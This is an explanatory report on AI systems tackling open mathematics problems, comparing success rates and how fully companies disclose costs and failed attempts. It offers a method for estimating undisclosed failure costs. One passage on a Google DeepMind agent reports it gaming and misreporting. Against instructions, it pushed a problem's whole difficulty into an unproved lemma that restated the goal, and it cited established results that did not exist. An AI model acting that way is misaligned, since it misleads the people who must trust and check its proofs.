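Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the same agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available in a public library, rather than selecting hard ones. The agent starts with a Lean file that has the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. Subagents based on the Gemini 3.1 Pro model rewrite the file, and Lean reports errors after each change. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, tries to fill small gaps, while a cheaper model ranks the unfinished versions so the search can focus on promising ones. The team ended the search if there was no proof after 3,000 working sessions.

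The agent solved nine statements, or 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 8.9%. For that count, the team checked by hand that each conjecture was correctly formalised and that nobody had proved it before.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the failures, which few teams do. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved on the grounds that it was an established result, but the team found that no such result existed. Lean rejects both kinds of gap automatically, whereas a referee would have had to find them in a proof written in ordinary language.

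The paper's summary gives the cost as "a few hundred dollars" per problem, but that figure covers only the problems the agent solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the full cost of discovery, since they had to search all 353 statements to learn which were tractable. They call that search a significant computational investment but give no total for it. Their cost figures for the agents that use AlphaProof also exclude AlphaProof itself, which added about $60 per problem.

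After the main run, the team tested simpler agents on the nine solved statements. The most basic one, which only alternates between Gemini and Lean, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems and about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. But these nine are the problems the full agent solved, so they exclude any that only the basic agent would have solved. It is therefore unknown which agent would have been more cost-efficient across all 353.

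### Seven hundred problems without Lean

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what happens when people have to check the proofs. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and has a component that checks them, which marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found the other twelve ambiguous.

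Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, although every one had passed Aletheia's own checker. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some problem statements contained a copying error or omitted a condition, but more often Aletheia had misinterpreted an ambiguous term. In one case the mistake was in Erdős's own paper.

That left 13 answers that were correct and addressed the intended problem. For five of them, Aletheia had found a solution already in print. For another three, it produced its own solution, and the team later found an earlier one. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only five answers seemed new, and three of those solved only one part of a problem with several parts.

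The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and it may fall again. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a review from November, credits the study with four. The team's own experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

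Five new results from 700 problems is a rate of 0.7%, or 0.3% if only complete solutions count. The true rate could be higher or lower. Nobody on the team evaluated the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker had rejected, and some of them may have been right. On the other hand, at least eight of the 700 problems were not open.

The effort that Feng and colleagues describe is mostly human. They graded 40 answers for every new result, and the slowest part was finding out whether a correct solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. They published the full breakdown on Tao's advice, and they relate it to the common claim that AI is accelerating science. They argue that the evidence for this claim usually consists of cases in which AI finished a task faster than a person would have, and that it omits the hours people spend checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors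 and searching for uncredited sources.

### AlphaEvolve and the problem of partial success

Some problems have no sharp line between success and failure. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes computer programs and improves them over many generations, keeping the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner describe its results on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. It did poorly on some number theory problems, even with hints from experts.

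The goal in many of these tasks is a construction that is as large, small or efficient as possible, so a run can fall short of the record, equal it or beat it by a tiny margin. Equalling the record counts as a failure under the definition used here, because the result is not new. Counting it as a solution would make AlphaEvolve look far more successful than the systems that had to settle open conjectures, though the definition does seem harsh for a general-purpose tool that matches decades of specialised work in most of its trials.

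### First Proof

Unlike open problems, the problems in the First Proof tests are known to be solvable, because each has a short unpublished proof. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten such problems and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the answers. The organisers wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that the list should not yet count as a benchmark. Scientific American reported that no AI system came close to solving all ten, though Harvard FAS reported that participants solved at least six between them.

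OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, which is unusual for a company. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company judged at least five of them likely to be correct. It had earlier believed that its answer to the second problem was also correct, but withdrew that claim. Because the failures are public too, outsiders can calculate a success rate of about 50% across the ten problems.

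The published results don't give a success rate per attempt, because for some problems OpenAI published the best of "a few attempts", as selected by a person. Staff also suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* says this human input broke the project's rules. The disclosure was still more useful than a list of five solved problems would have been, because it let mathematicians see which problems the model had failed to solve and find the error in the second proof.

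For the next round, in May and June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they accepted only public models or software built on them, and allowed 24 hours for all ten problems, with no token limit and no human help. Before the test, the contributors had tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten final problems, and the organisers dropped two candidates because an existing result nearly answered them. This screening made the list harder than a random sample of unpublished lemmas.

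Four systems produced 39 answers to ten problems, with one answer missing because of a technical fault. At least one system gave a passing answer to seven of the problems. On two more, the best answer needed major revisions, and on the tenth, a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress. The count of seven takes the best of the four systems' answers to each problem. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best single system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. These counts are ranges because some answers were on the border between minor and major revisions.

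The systems did best where a similar result had already been published. Three of them solved the second problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a related question. Several answers copied that paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it. A correct solution to another problem, on random processes, used a method that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Both kinds of solution count as a pass, although a mathematician would learn much more from the latter.

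Failures were expensive here too. According to Howlett, the charges of almost $1,000 mentioned earlier, nearly three times ProofCouncil's average per problem, were for wrong answers. The referees met at Harvard for two days to check the answers. If all thirty attended throughout, they spent 60 working days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half per answer, right or wrong, and more than eight days per problem solved.

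A third round followed in the autumn, with results that *From Solvers to Research* dates to 14 October. The best of the five systems earned nine passes out of ten, the next three earned seven, four and three, and the worst earned none. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds because the problems, rules and systems all changed. In February, companies could use unreleased models with human help, but in June the organisers excluded both, so a change in scores between those two rounds is a poor measure of progress.

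### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| System and list | Tried | Solved | Success rate by problems | Cost per solution, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems marked open | 700 | 5, three of them in part | 0.7% | Not stated |
| AlphaProof Nexus, formal Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Not stated |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | Not stated |
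| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's selection, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | About $10,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's selection, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% | Over $44,000 |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof round two | 9 | 6 | 67% | About $525 |

Together, the three Erdős studies report 16 solutions from 1,121 problems, or 1.4%, using the single-attempt run for GPT-6 Astra. This total counts many problems two or three times because all three lists come from the same website. The oldest study, from December 2025, supplies 62% of the 1,121, so the pooled rate mostly reflects the performance of a model that later ones have overtaken.

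The list also gets harder as people and AI systems solve the easy problems. Bloom's website listed 483 problems as solved when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper at the start of 2026, and 565 by September. Some of those 82 additions were old solutions that somebody had found, but each one removed a problem that a later model might have solved quickly. A better model can therefore get a lower score on the remaining problems. Bloom also made the list harder by choosing difficult problems on purpose.

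Solving the same numbered problem can mean different things in different studies. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden numbers, which describe how long a sequence must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gaps between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit, and Tsoukalas and colleagues counted this as one of their nine. In Adamczewski and Bloom's list, Problem 138 is a different question, about how fast the van der Waerden numbers themselves grow, and GPT-6 Astra did not solve it.

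The studies do share a large gap between the cost of a successful attempt and the cost per solution once failures are counted. GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the benchmark run cost $233 on average, but with failures included, each solution cost about 43 times as much, or roughly $10,000. For AlphaProof Nexus, the factor would be 353/9, or about 39, if failed searches cost as much as successful ones, but it was probably higher because successful searches stop early. At $300 a search, a factor of 39 turns "a few hundred dollars" into nearly $12,000 for each statement solved, close to the figure for GPT-6 Astra despite the different model and list. ProofCouncil's factor was much smaller because it solved most of its problems.

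Comparisons between systems are safest when they use the same list of problems and the same rules for counting results. On the 492 integer-sequence conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus proved 44, and Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147 in the test described in the previous section. Much of that increase is probably real, but the 44 had also passed a manual review of their wording and novelty, which removes some answers that Lean alone would accept. A fair comparison would apply the same review to all 147.

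## What have AI companies disclosed about cost and failures?

Outside mathematicians chose the ten First Proof problems that OpenAI attempted in February, so readers would have noticed if the company had left out a failure. OpenAI noted that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before their authors solved them. For most of the year's later announcements, the companies chose the problems themselves, so outsiders could learn how many a model had tried only if the company told them. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried when it announced ten results in August. It gave a partial list in September and a total of about 4,000 in October. Its cost figures have not become easier to use over the same period, because each release uses a different unit and covers a different part of the work.

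### May to July

*OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited its May disproof of the unit distance conjecture to a general-purpose reasoning model and said outside mathematicians had reviewed the result. A later OpenAI announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, adds that the company discovered the disproof "while evaluating an unreleased model". An evaluation normally means running a model on a list of problems and recording each result. OpenAI therefore probably knows how many other problems the same model failed to solve, and the successful run may have been a small part of the total cost.

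The Jacobian counterexample of July is unusually easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which send each point of a space to another point. It states that if the Jacobian determinant of such a map is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample is a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. A computer algebra program can confirm both properties. Readers can't tell from the formula how many candidates Claude tried and discarded first, whereas they can at least see from a long proof that somebody had to work through many steps.

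At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography. Willison put the company's spending at $100,000 in tokens. He also quoted one of the prompts, which began "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody had to repeat the instruction, so the project also took some human attention, which the $100,000 doesn't include.

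If the $100,000 is everything Anthropic spent on tokens for the project, it includes failed attempts, which makes it more useful than the cost of one successful run, even without a list of what failed. A few days later, OpenAI put the cost of tokens for ten mathematical results at about $2,000. That figure covers only the tokens needed to find solutions, so the two shouldn't be compared as prices.

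### The $2,000 figure

OpenAI produced the ten results of 1 August with an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. One result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which predicted that certain groups could each be identified from an associated algebraic structure. Another proves the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that cannot be approximated by finite ones in a particular sense. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* notes that a third result improved a bound from 1978 on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions.

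OpenAI gave a price of "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates" for the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that was already on sale. Slashdot presented the $2,000 in its headline as the price of the whole set, or about $200 a problem. But Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, so the total could be up to $20,000.

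The first reading fits the wording better, since "total" and "these problems" most naturally refer to all ten. But "total" could also mean the sum of every agent's tokens on a single problem. Willison's post also includes a description of the problems that isn't in OpenAI's announcement, so he may have taken the price from another document or an earlier version of the page. The later benchmark results weakly support the lower figure, since GPT-6 Astra's two successes in Adamczewski and Bloom's test each cost less than $250, well below $2,000. However, the August problems may have been harder, and the two prices use different rates.

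The phrase "needed to find solutions" also limits the figure to problems the model solved. The figure may or may not include failed attempts at those ten problems. If OpenAI ran the model fifty times on one of them and only the last run succeeded, "needed" could mean all fifty runs or just the last.

The figure also seems to exclude the cost of writing up the results. OpenAI's staff turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) puts the resulting document at 249 pages. The announcement gives no price for this work or for checking the Lean statements. Pricing the tokens at Sol's rates also makes them look cheaper, since the public price of GPT-6 Astra turned out to be about twice as high.

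The number of problems solved is less clear than "ten" suggests. OpenAI called the results "a selection", so it may have had others that it did not publish. It said each one "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem. For example, the construction of a non-sofic group settles its question completely, while the new sphere-packing bounds improve on older ones without giving the exact answer. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, draws the same distinction. One of the ten entries also resolves two Erdős problems, numbers 146 and 180. Even a reader who knew how many problems OpenAI had tried would need to decide whether to divide that number by ten, by eleven or by the number of complete solutions.

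The announcement does not include the number of problems tried. A few weeks later, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a rumour on the social network Mathstodon, quoting a mathematics blog that had heard that OpenAI "tried something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions", a success rate of about 2%. The number is plausible for an evaluation of this kind, but it is third-hand and has no named source, so it doesn't count as a disclosure.

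OpenAI was more open about the successful attempts. It published a Lean certificate for each result and the model's own narration of its thinking for every solution. These narrations can help a mathematician see where an idea came from, but they are much less useful for estimating the odds of solving another problem, because they follow searches that succeeded. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered results in the same fields as part of the news about the model, so by then the August work was helping to introduce a product.

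### Navier–Stokes and the other Millennium problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. It was one of six still unsolved when OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

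OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the effort in unusual detail. The company had been training a new internal model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It then assigned groups of agents running on the new model to every open Millennium problem, a few other important problems and a set of easier ones.

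Nearly 100 agents first solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found a proof that a singularity can form. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

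OpenAI's staff steered the search by the 10,000 agents. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always remains smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The successful group had received ideas from other groups, so the cost of its proof includes some of the work done by groups that did not find one.

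Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion output tokens. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens, or 43%. The larger total improves on the August figure because it includes work on problems the model did not solve.

The split between the 130 billion tokens and the other 170 billion probably doesn't separate successful work from failed work. The 170 billion may include the solution of the Euler problem, and the 130 billion probably includes a lot of failed work on Navier–Stokes. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D ask for an example of breakdown and allow a force. OpenAI's proof uses a force and establishes C and D, so A and B are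 still open. The groups working on A and B were therefore unsuccessful, and OpenAI did not report their tokens separately.

The count also leaves out input tokens. There could be many of these, since thousands of agents exchanged millions of messages and one message may reach many agents. OpenAI also does not make clear whether the total includes the 17 hours of work in Lean, which a different model carried out.

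OpenAI's written account gives no cost in dollars. On a call with reporters, executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but cautioned that outsiders don't know what the internal model costs to run. The two figures are compatible because the executives were describing one problem while Willison's calculation covers all the problems, and because a public price can be well above what a company pays to run its own model.

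OpenAI reported much less about the problems it did not solve. It did not name the "few other high-impact problems" or say how many there were. It also did not say how far the agents had got on the other five Millennium problems before being moved. It tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one, which is the only success rate readers can calculate from the announcement.

That rate is hard to interpret because the other five attempts, unlike those in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, had no fixed budget. OpenAI's staff withdrew agents from a problem as soon as another looked more promising. An abandoned attempt still costs money, but it is weaker evidence that the model could not have solved the problem.

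Later reports suggest that some of these problems were closer to being solved than the September result implied. That month, The Information published Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* and indexed it under the Hodge conjecture, a question about the shapes that polynomial equations define. In October, OpenAI reported advances related to three of the remaining five problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, though it had not solved all three. A full list of the September failures would have been a useful record of the model at that date but a poor forecast of what would happen even a month later.

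The announcement also raised the question of where the model's ideas came from. The effort was prompted by a rumour about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. OpenAI offered to show them all of its prompts, which would help an outsider judge how much guidance the agents had received, but not how much the model had learned in training.

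### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, and disclosed that it had given a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) describes these as research problems that the unreleased model attempted during testing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists several of the results in his own field. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute, and a proof that random choices don't help algorithms with very little memory.

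The total of 4,000 problems is the most useful number that OpenAI has published about its failures, because it shows that more than nine in ten produced no published result. A precise success rate is harder to calculate, because the 372 are groups rather than individual problems and many of the results are partial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI assessed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The success rate is about 9% if every group counts and about 6% if only full solutions count.

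Some of the results also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and one of the new papers extends that answer to fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other results from the same release. A fatal error in either would leave this proof incomplete too, and the number of solved problems could fall by two.

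OpenAI keeps a public record of corrections alongside the papers. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. At that point, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, so readers had to check more than 200 in some other way. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Because proofs can be withdrawn, any citation of the figure of 372 should include a date.

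#### Three hours for the average result

OpenAI reported the cost in yet another unit. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro is the company's most expensive consumer subscription, and its models can work on a single question for a long time. The comparison gives subscribers a sense of scale but not a price, because the model was not on sale and OpenAI charges subscribers by the month. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours corresponds to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and stress that the estimate is very rough.

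The three-hour average is per result, so it does not describe the more than 90% of listed problems for which the model found nothing. If the model worked longer when it was stuck, as GPT-6 Astra did in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a typical failure would have taken more than three hours. It might have taken less if the model gave up early on problems it judged hopeless. OpenAI's announcement refers readers to the company's GitHub repository for computing estimates and statistics on attempted problems.

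An average can also hide a wide spread. If 371 results took two hours each and one took 374 hours, the average would still be three. This matters because OpenAI did not obtain the most celebrated result in the release by its usual method. The Riemann hypothesis predicts the exact location of certain zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The October paper proves a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by ruling out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. (On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.)

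The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in TechSpot, wrote that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. Leech and colleagues infer from OpenAI's remark about a different procedure that the result needed far more than three hours of computing. Readers who apply the release's average cost to its most impressive theorem will probably arrive at a figure that is much too low.

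Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of the other results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. That is far fewer than September's 10,000 agents, and it makes the low average cost believable. However, OpenAI could have run the same prompt many times and published the best answer, so readers would need the number of runs per problem to calculate a success rate per attempt.

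OpenAI also published less about each result in October than it had in August. All ten August solutions came with a narration of the model's thinking, but only ten of the 372 October results came with a summary of its reasoning. According to Leech and colleagues, the prompts are available for the same ten. They object to the summaries being called "reasoning traces" in the repository, because they are condensed accounts. Outsiders can't tell whether these ten results are typical, or how much help a typical prompt gave the model.

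#### The work left to readers

The work of understanding the papers fell largely to other people. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. On the evening of the release, she told him that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. She had to ask Astra for the main properties of one construction, and it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the text. Aaronson wrote that, as far as he could tell, almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. The computing that readers like Moshkovitz use to decipher a paper is part of the cost of its result, but the readers pay for it instead of OpenAI.

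OpenAI has accepted some responsibility for this work. With the October release, it promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Later that month it announced three further results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. If these groups recorded their hours, their records would show how much human time it takes to turn a machine-written proof into something mathematicians can use, which no token count includes.

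### The 45% success rate

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer compare the October rate of 372 out of 4,000 with a 45% rate that they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. For the 45%, they cite a post on X by Elliot Glazer. The 45% figure does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of the ten results or in its account of the Navier–Stokes effort, and readers could not calculate it from either because neither gives the total number of problems tried.

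The 45% may be accurate for a different list of problems, in which case the comparison with October depends on how the two lists differ. A model could score 45% on problems its developers chose as suitable and 9% on a broad collection of famous ones. The earlier test might also have allowed more computing per problem or counted partial results differently. Without knowing which problems were tested and how much computing was used to reach 45%, we can't conclude from the lower October rate that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was exaggerated.

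### OpenAI's three main releases compared

| | Ten results, 1 August | Navier–Stokes, 8 September | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | Not given in the announcement | Six Millennium problems, "a few" others and some easier ones | About 4,000 |
| Results | Ten, some of them partial | Navier–Stokes and a version of the Euler problem | 372 groups, about 63% of them full solutions |
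| Cost given | Roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices | "Millions of dollars"; about 300 billion output tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| What the cost covers | Tokens needed to find the solutions | Dollars: solving Navier–Stokes. Tokens: all problems | The average result |
| What the cost leaves out | Problems without a solution; manuscripts and Lean | Input tokens; staff time | Problems without a result; readers' work |
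| Account of the model's reasoning | A narration for every solution | A description of the search | Summaries for ten results |

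## How can outsiders estimate the failures that are not disclosed?

None of OpenAI's three releases includes the cost of attempts at problems that its models failed to solve. Outsiders can still estimate that cost from a few numbers, some of which the company has published. The estimate is usually a wide range, so it helps to state which assumption makes it wide.

### The method

1. Decide what counts as a solution, and count the solutions (K). Partial results, rediscoveries and withdrawn proofs are the usual doubtful cases.
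2. Find the number of problems tried (N), or a lower and an upper bound. The published solutions plus any failures that staff have mentioned give a lower bound. If the company has revealed which list it worked from, the length of the list gives an upper bound.
3. Estimate the average spending on a solved problem (s), and the ratio (r) of spending on an unsolved problem to spending on a solved one.
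4. Multiply:

 total cost = s × [K + r × (N − K)]

 cost per solution = total cost / K

5. Vary each input between its lowest and highest plausible value, one at a time, and report which of them changes the answer most.

The ratio r is often the hardest input to find, but two tests described earlier give some guidance. If their failed attempts used the full budget, r was about 1.3 in Adamczewski and Bloom's test ($300 against $233) and 5 in Adamczewski's test on integer sequences ($50 against $10). It can also be below 1 if the model stops early on problems that look hopeless. Repeat runs count too, so a company that makes one run at each problem it solves and three equally long runs at each of the others has an r of 3.

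### The October release

The cost of the October release is the easiest to estimate, because OpenAI disclosed that its model tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues put the cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each unsolved problem cost as much as a solved one, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 reported results, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 (63%) that OpenAI described as fully solved.

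The table shows how these figures change with the cost of failure.

| Cost of an unsolved problem, relative to a solved one | Total cost | Per reported result | Per full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $0.2–2.2 million | $590–5,900 | $930–9,300 |
| Equal | $0.4–4 million | $1,100–11,000 | $1,700–17,000 |
| Twice | $0.8–7.6 million | $2,100–21,000 | $3,300–33,000 |
| Five times | $1.9–18.5 million | $5,000–50,000 | $7,900–79,000 |

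More than 90% of the problems ended without a result, so doubling the cost of each failure nearly doubles the total. The price of a successful run is uncertain by a factor of ten, which affects the total slightly more than the length of failed runs does. Whether one counts all results or only full solutions matters least, changing the total by a factor of 1.6.

OpenAI could settle which row is right by publishing the average compute used per problem across all 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement gives an average only for the results, as do Leech and colleagues, who cite the company's GitHub repository. Most of the results came from a single agent, so large teams of agents probably did not work on the unsolved problems either. However, a single agent can still run for five times as long when it is stuck.

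### The August release and the rumour of 500 problems

The number of problems tried for the ten results of August is unknown. The only public figure is a rumour of about 500, and its earliest source is *OpenAI, updated* (2026) by Persiflage, the pen name of the mathematician Frank Calegari. On 2 August, the day after the release, Calegari wrote a post titled "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!" Three weeks later he quoted an unnamed contact who had picked up the figure as "word on the math streets of SF". Calegari did not know how much of an insider the contact was or who the contact's sources were. He thought the number was in the expected range, but acknowledged that this might be confirmation bias. The later post by theHigherGeometer added no evidence.

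Suppose that OpenAI's figure of $2,000 covers the ten solved problems and nothing else, so each cost $200. If unsolved problems cost the same, the estimate depends entirely on the number tried:

| Problems tried | Success rate by problems | Total cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 500 (the rumour) | 2% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
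| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 4,000 (as in October) | 0.25% | $800,000 | $80,000 |

If we disregard the rumour, the cost per result could be anywhere from $200 to $80,000. If Willison's reading is right and OpenAI spent up to $2,000 on each solved problem, every dollar figure in the table could be up to ten times higher.

The first row is almost certainly wrong. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. His remark suggests that the failed attempts were not much longer than the successful ones, but it doesn't help us choose between 100 problems and 1,000.

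In an online discussion of the release, one participant guessed that the whole project had cost 10 to 100 times the stated $2,000. The participant reasoned that $200 per solution was close to what a recent Google DeepMind agent had spent on its successes, so OpenAI's figure probably excluded failures too, but did not calculate the multiple. If failures cost as much as successes, the guess implies that OpenAI tried between 100 and 1,000 problems. The rumoured 500 falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence for the rumour.

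Adamczewski and Bloom's test provides better support because it used a pre-release version of the same model. GPT-6 Astra solved 2.9% of their conjectures at about $10,100 per solution, close to the 2% and $10,000 that follow from the rumour. The match is inexact because the two lists of problems differ and OpenAI priced its tokens at the rates of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's own rates, the August estimate would be at least $20,000 per result. Still, even without believing the rumour, an outsider should expect this model to solve only a few per cent of hard open problems.

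The number of solutions is also uncertain. A commenter on Calegari's post had heard that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, and Calegari replied that he didn't know how these affected the success rate. If OpenAI had solved another 20 of the 500 problems, the rate would be 6% and the cost per solution about $3,300. But the unreleased results may have been less important than the ten that OpenAI chose to publish. Calegari thought AI could clearly generate a huge number of results that would merit a reasonable, though not necessarily good, journal if humans had written them.

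### Navier–Stokes and the unsolved Millennium problems

In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI did not disclose how much it spent on each problem that the agents failed to solve. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's totals leave about 170 billion for everything else. At the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, the output tokens for the five Millennium problems that stayed unsolved therefore cost at most $8.5 million, or $1.7 million per problem on average.

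The remainder also includes work on the Euler problem, which the agents solved, but this work probably makes little difference to the total. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. To convert these into tokens, suppose the 10,000 agents in the successful Navier–Stokes group wrote all 130 billion tokens. If they worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 150,000 tokens an hour. If they started after the 50 hours on Euler, they had 38 hours and each wrote about 340,000 tokens an hour. At those rates, the Euler solution took 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens, at most 1% of the remainder, and cost roughly $40,000 to $90,000.

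Outsiders cannot divide the rest of the 170 billion tokens between the five unsolved Millennium problems and the other problems, because OpenAI did not publish agent counts or hours for any of them. The agents may have spent nearly all of the 170 billion on the Millennium problems, or only a small part. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the Riemann hypothesis, for example, received a serious effort or a few hours' work before OpenAI moved the agents to Navier–Stokes.

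The executives' remark about "millions of dollars", reported by Axios, gives a rough check on the price. If they meant at least $2 million for the 130 billion output tokens used on Navier–Stokes, the rate was at least $15 per million tokens. At that rate, the other 170 billion tokens cost at least $2.6 million, so the work outside Navier–Stokes probably cost millions of dollars too.

Input tokens could change these totals considerably. GPT-6 Astra's input price is $10 per million tokens, or $1 for cached input, which is text the system has recently processed and stored. If the agents read ten tokens for every one they wrote, the output for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and the input would add $1.3 million if all of it was cached or $13 million if none was.

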